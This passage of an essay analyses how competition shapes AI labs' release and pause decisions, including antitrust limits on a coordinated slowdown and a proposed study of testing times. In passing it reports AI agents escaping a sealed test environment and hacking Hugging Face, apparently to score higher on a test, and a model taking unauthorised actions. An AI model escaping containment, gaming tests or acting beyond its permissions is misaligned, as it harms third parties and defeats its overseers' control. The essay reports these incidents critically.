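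Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but it is harder to doubt that the staff moves were a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

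Anthropic also had reputational reasons to act. Nolan reports that over 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe lab. If the company was responding to its critics, competition over reputation pushed it towards more caution.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that investors were rewarding safety, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.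 Still, the rise is notable because a pause in work would hardly be expected to attract more money from investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training before, but after something had gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI paused again in September after a second escape, according to a headline in Fortune. Anthropic had meanwhile paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Stopping after an accident shows less restraint than stopping before one, but the lab still gives up time while its rivals carry on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that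 such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### Meta waits until it can compete

Meta's delay of Muse Spark is a different kind of counterexample, because concern about rivals slowed the release. Duprey writes in *Meta Platforms Finally Releases Muse Spark* that Meta postponed the model in March 2026 after internal tests showed it fell short of rivals such as Google's Gemini 3. Llama 4 had been an embarrassment the previous year, and Meta evidently preferred a delay to another embarrassment.

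When Muse Spark came out that spring, it scored 52 on a combined index of tests. Google's and OpenAI's best models each scored 57, and Anthropic's scored 53. Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day, while the S&P 500 rose 2.5%. If Meta's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, about 3.5 points of the rise were specific to the company. So investors seem to have been pleased with a model that came fourth. This roughly fits the comparison with fund managers, which predicts that Meta only needed to be near the others. But this is only one day's trading, and investors may have been relieved that Meta had released a model at all.

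Nothing in Duprey's account suggests that Meta used the extra weeks for safety work. A lab that delays a release to catch up on performance has time for more safety tests, but it can just as easily use that time to raise its benchmark scores.

Muse Spark is also closer to imitation than the cases above. Meta had been the best-known American lab to let people download its leading models, but it released this one as a closed model, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. Meta may have had its own reasons, such as wanting to charge for access. If it was copying the other labs, that could well have made the model safer, since a lab can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after release.

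### Models that never reach a leaderboard

A lab that withholds its strongest model gives up whatever rank it would have earned. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources. She reports that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

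Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, though the companies have so far kept the models internal. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

A lab that holds a model back can still compete by using it to write code and run experiments, which may be worth more to the lab than a few weeks at the top of Arena. Holding the model back also doesn't remove the danger. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to score higher on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal testing.

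If labs leave more of their models unreleased, studies of release decisions will miss a growing part of the risk. Leaderboards can only reward labs for models they release, so they should have the least influence on models that are never released, and the pressure to build those models quickly must come from other sources.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

If competition makes labs hurry, the obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the statement, each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

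Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a lab that believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If the others won't stop, the lab lowers the odds by stopping alone. But every lab that considers itself the most careful can make this argument, and at most one of them is right about being the most careful.

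Competition between labs may not be a true prisoner's dilemma. If each lab would prefer to slow down once it knew that the others had, the situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms can both stop if each quickly learns that the other has. Reliable information about each other might then be enough to keep labs to an agreement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would break it unless someone punished them for doing so. Anthropic seems to have had something like this in mind in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all.

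On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check what the company was doing. He also called for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging".

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between labs to release models more slowly because racing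 is unsafe looks similar. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend, since each lab could still release its models as soon as they passed the tests.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that labs needn't wait for one. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

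Government officials were also skeptical of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the labs that are already ahead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration took this view, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

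Labs may not need an antitrust waiver for most of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. It is less clear whether existing law permits an agreed slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

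The law also allows labs to copy one another. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and a rival that sees this and independently decides to do the same hasn't agreed to anything. Johnson reads Anthropic's delay partly as an attempt to encourage other labs to slow down. If they follow, the labs will all have slowed down without making an agreement that might be illegal. But if a lab publicly praises a rival's restraint and then matches it, a future plaintiff could cite this as evidence of an agreement.

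### What a handful of cases can't settle

The cases above are not a fair sample of releases, because journalists write about releases when something went wrong or someone complained. The table gives the dates of four of them, each with the most recent major release by another large American lab.

| Model | Released | Latest rival release | Days since | Reported testing time | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
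| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Llama 3, 18 April | 25 | One week | 87 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February | 26 | Not known | About 3 weeks later |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Llama 4, 5 April | 11 | Under a week for some testers | Same day |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 17 | Not known | Same day |

All four came out within four weeks of a rival's model, which sounds like a race. But suppose that five labs each release a major model every 90 days, on dates that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least one of a lab's four rivals has released something in the previous 28 days is

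$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{28}{90}\right)^4 \approx 0.77$$

Four releases in a row would meet that condition by coincidence 36% of the time. Labs released models slightly less often than that in 2024, so the true figure is probably lower. But when releases are this frequent, almost any rushed launch will come shortly after a rival's.

How soon a developer publishes safety results doesn't reliably show how thoroughly it tested the model. OpenAI published o3's safety results on the day of release, although some testers had less than a week to test it.

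Even a complete record of hurried releases wouldn't show that leaderboards caused them. A lab would release early after a competitor's strong launch whether it wanted to keep its customers, raise money before a rival does, take first place on Arena, or help its country stay ahead of China.

To separate these, researchers would need the same facts about every major release, including the uneventful ones: how many days the lab and outside testers had with the final model, how long after launch the safety report came out, and what rivals had released in the meantime. They could then estimate something like

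$$T = a_{\text{lab}} + b\,L + c\,F + \text{other causes}$$

where *T* is the number of days of testing and *a* is the lab's usual figure. *L* is 1 if a rival launched a major model in the previous month, and *F* is 1 if that model also took first place on a leaderboard. If labs respond to competition in general, *b* will be negative. If they respond to rank as well, *c* will be negative too, because losing first place will shorten the tests by more than an ordinary launch does. A better model is more likely to take first place and is also a bigger commercial threat, so the comparison would work best between rivals' models with nearly equal scores, some of which just reached the top and some of which just missed it.

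Detecting a small difference in testing times would take many releases. If testing times typically vary by 15 days for all sorts of reasons, researchers would need about 144 releases in each of two equal groups to have a good chance of detecting a 5-day difference between them. Five labs that each release four major models a year would take over 14 years to produce all 288. A 15-day difference would require only about 16 releases in each group, which the same labs would produce in less than two years.

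Launch and safety report dates are already public, and leaderboards keep their history, so someone could collect this data in a few weeks. Testing times are missing because labs seldom publish them. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including staff from METR and SecureBio, could record them there. Similar arrangements at other labs would make a comparison possible.
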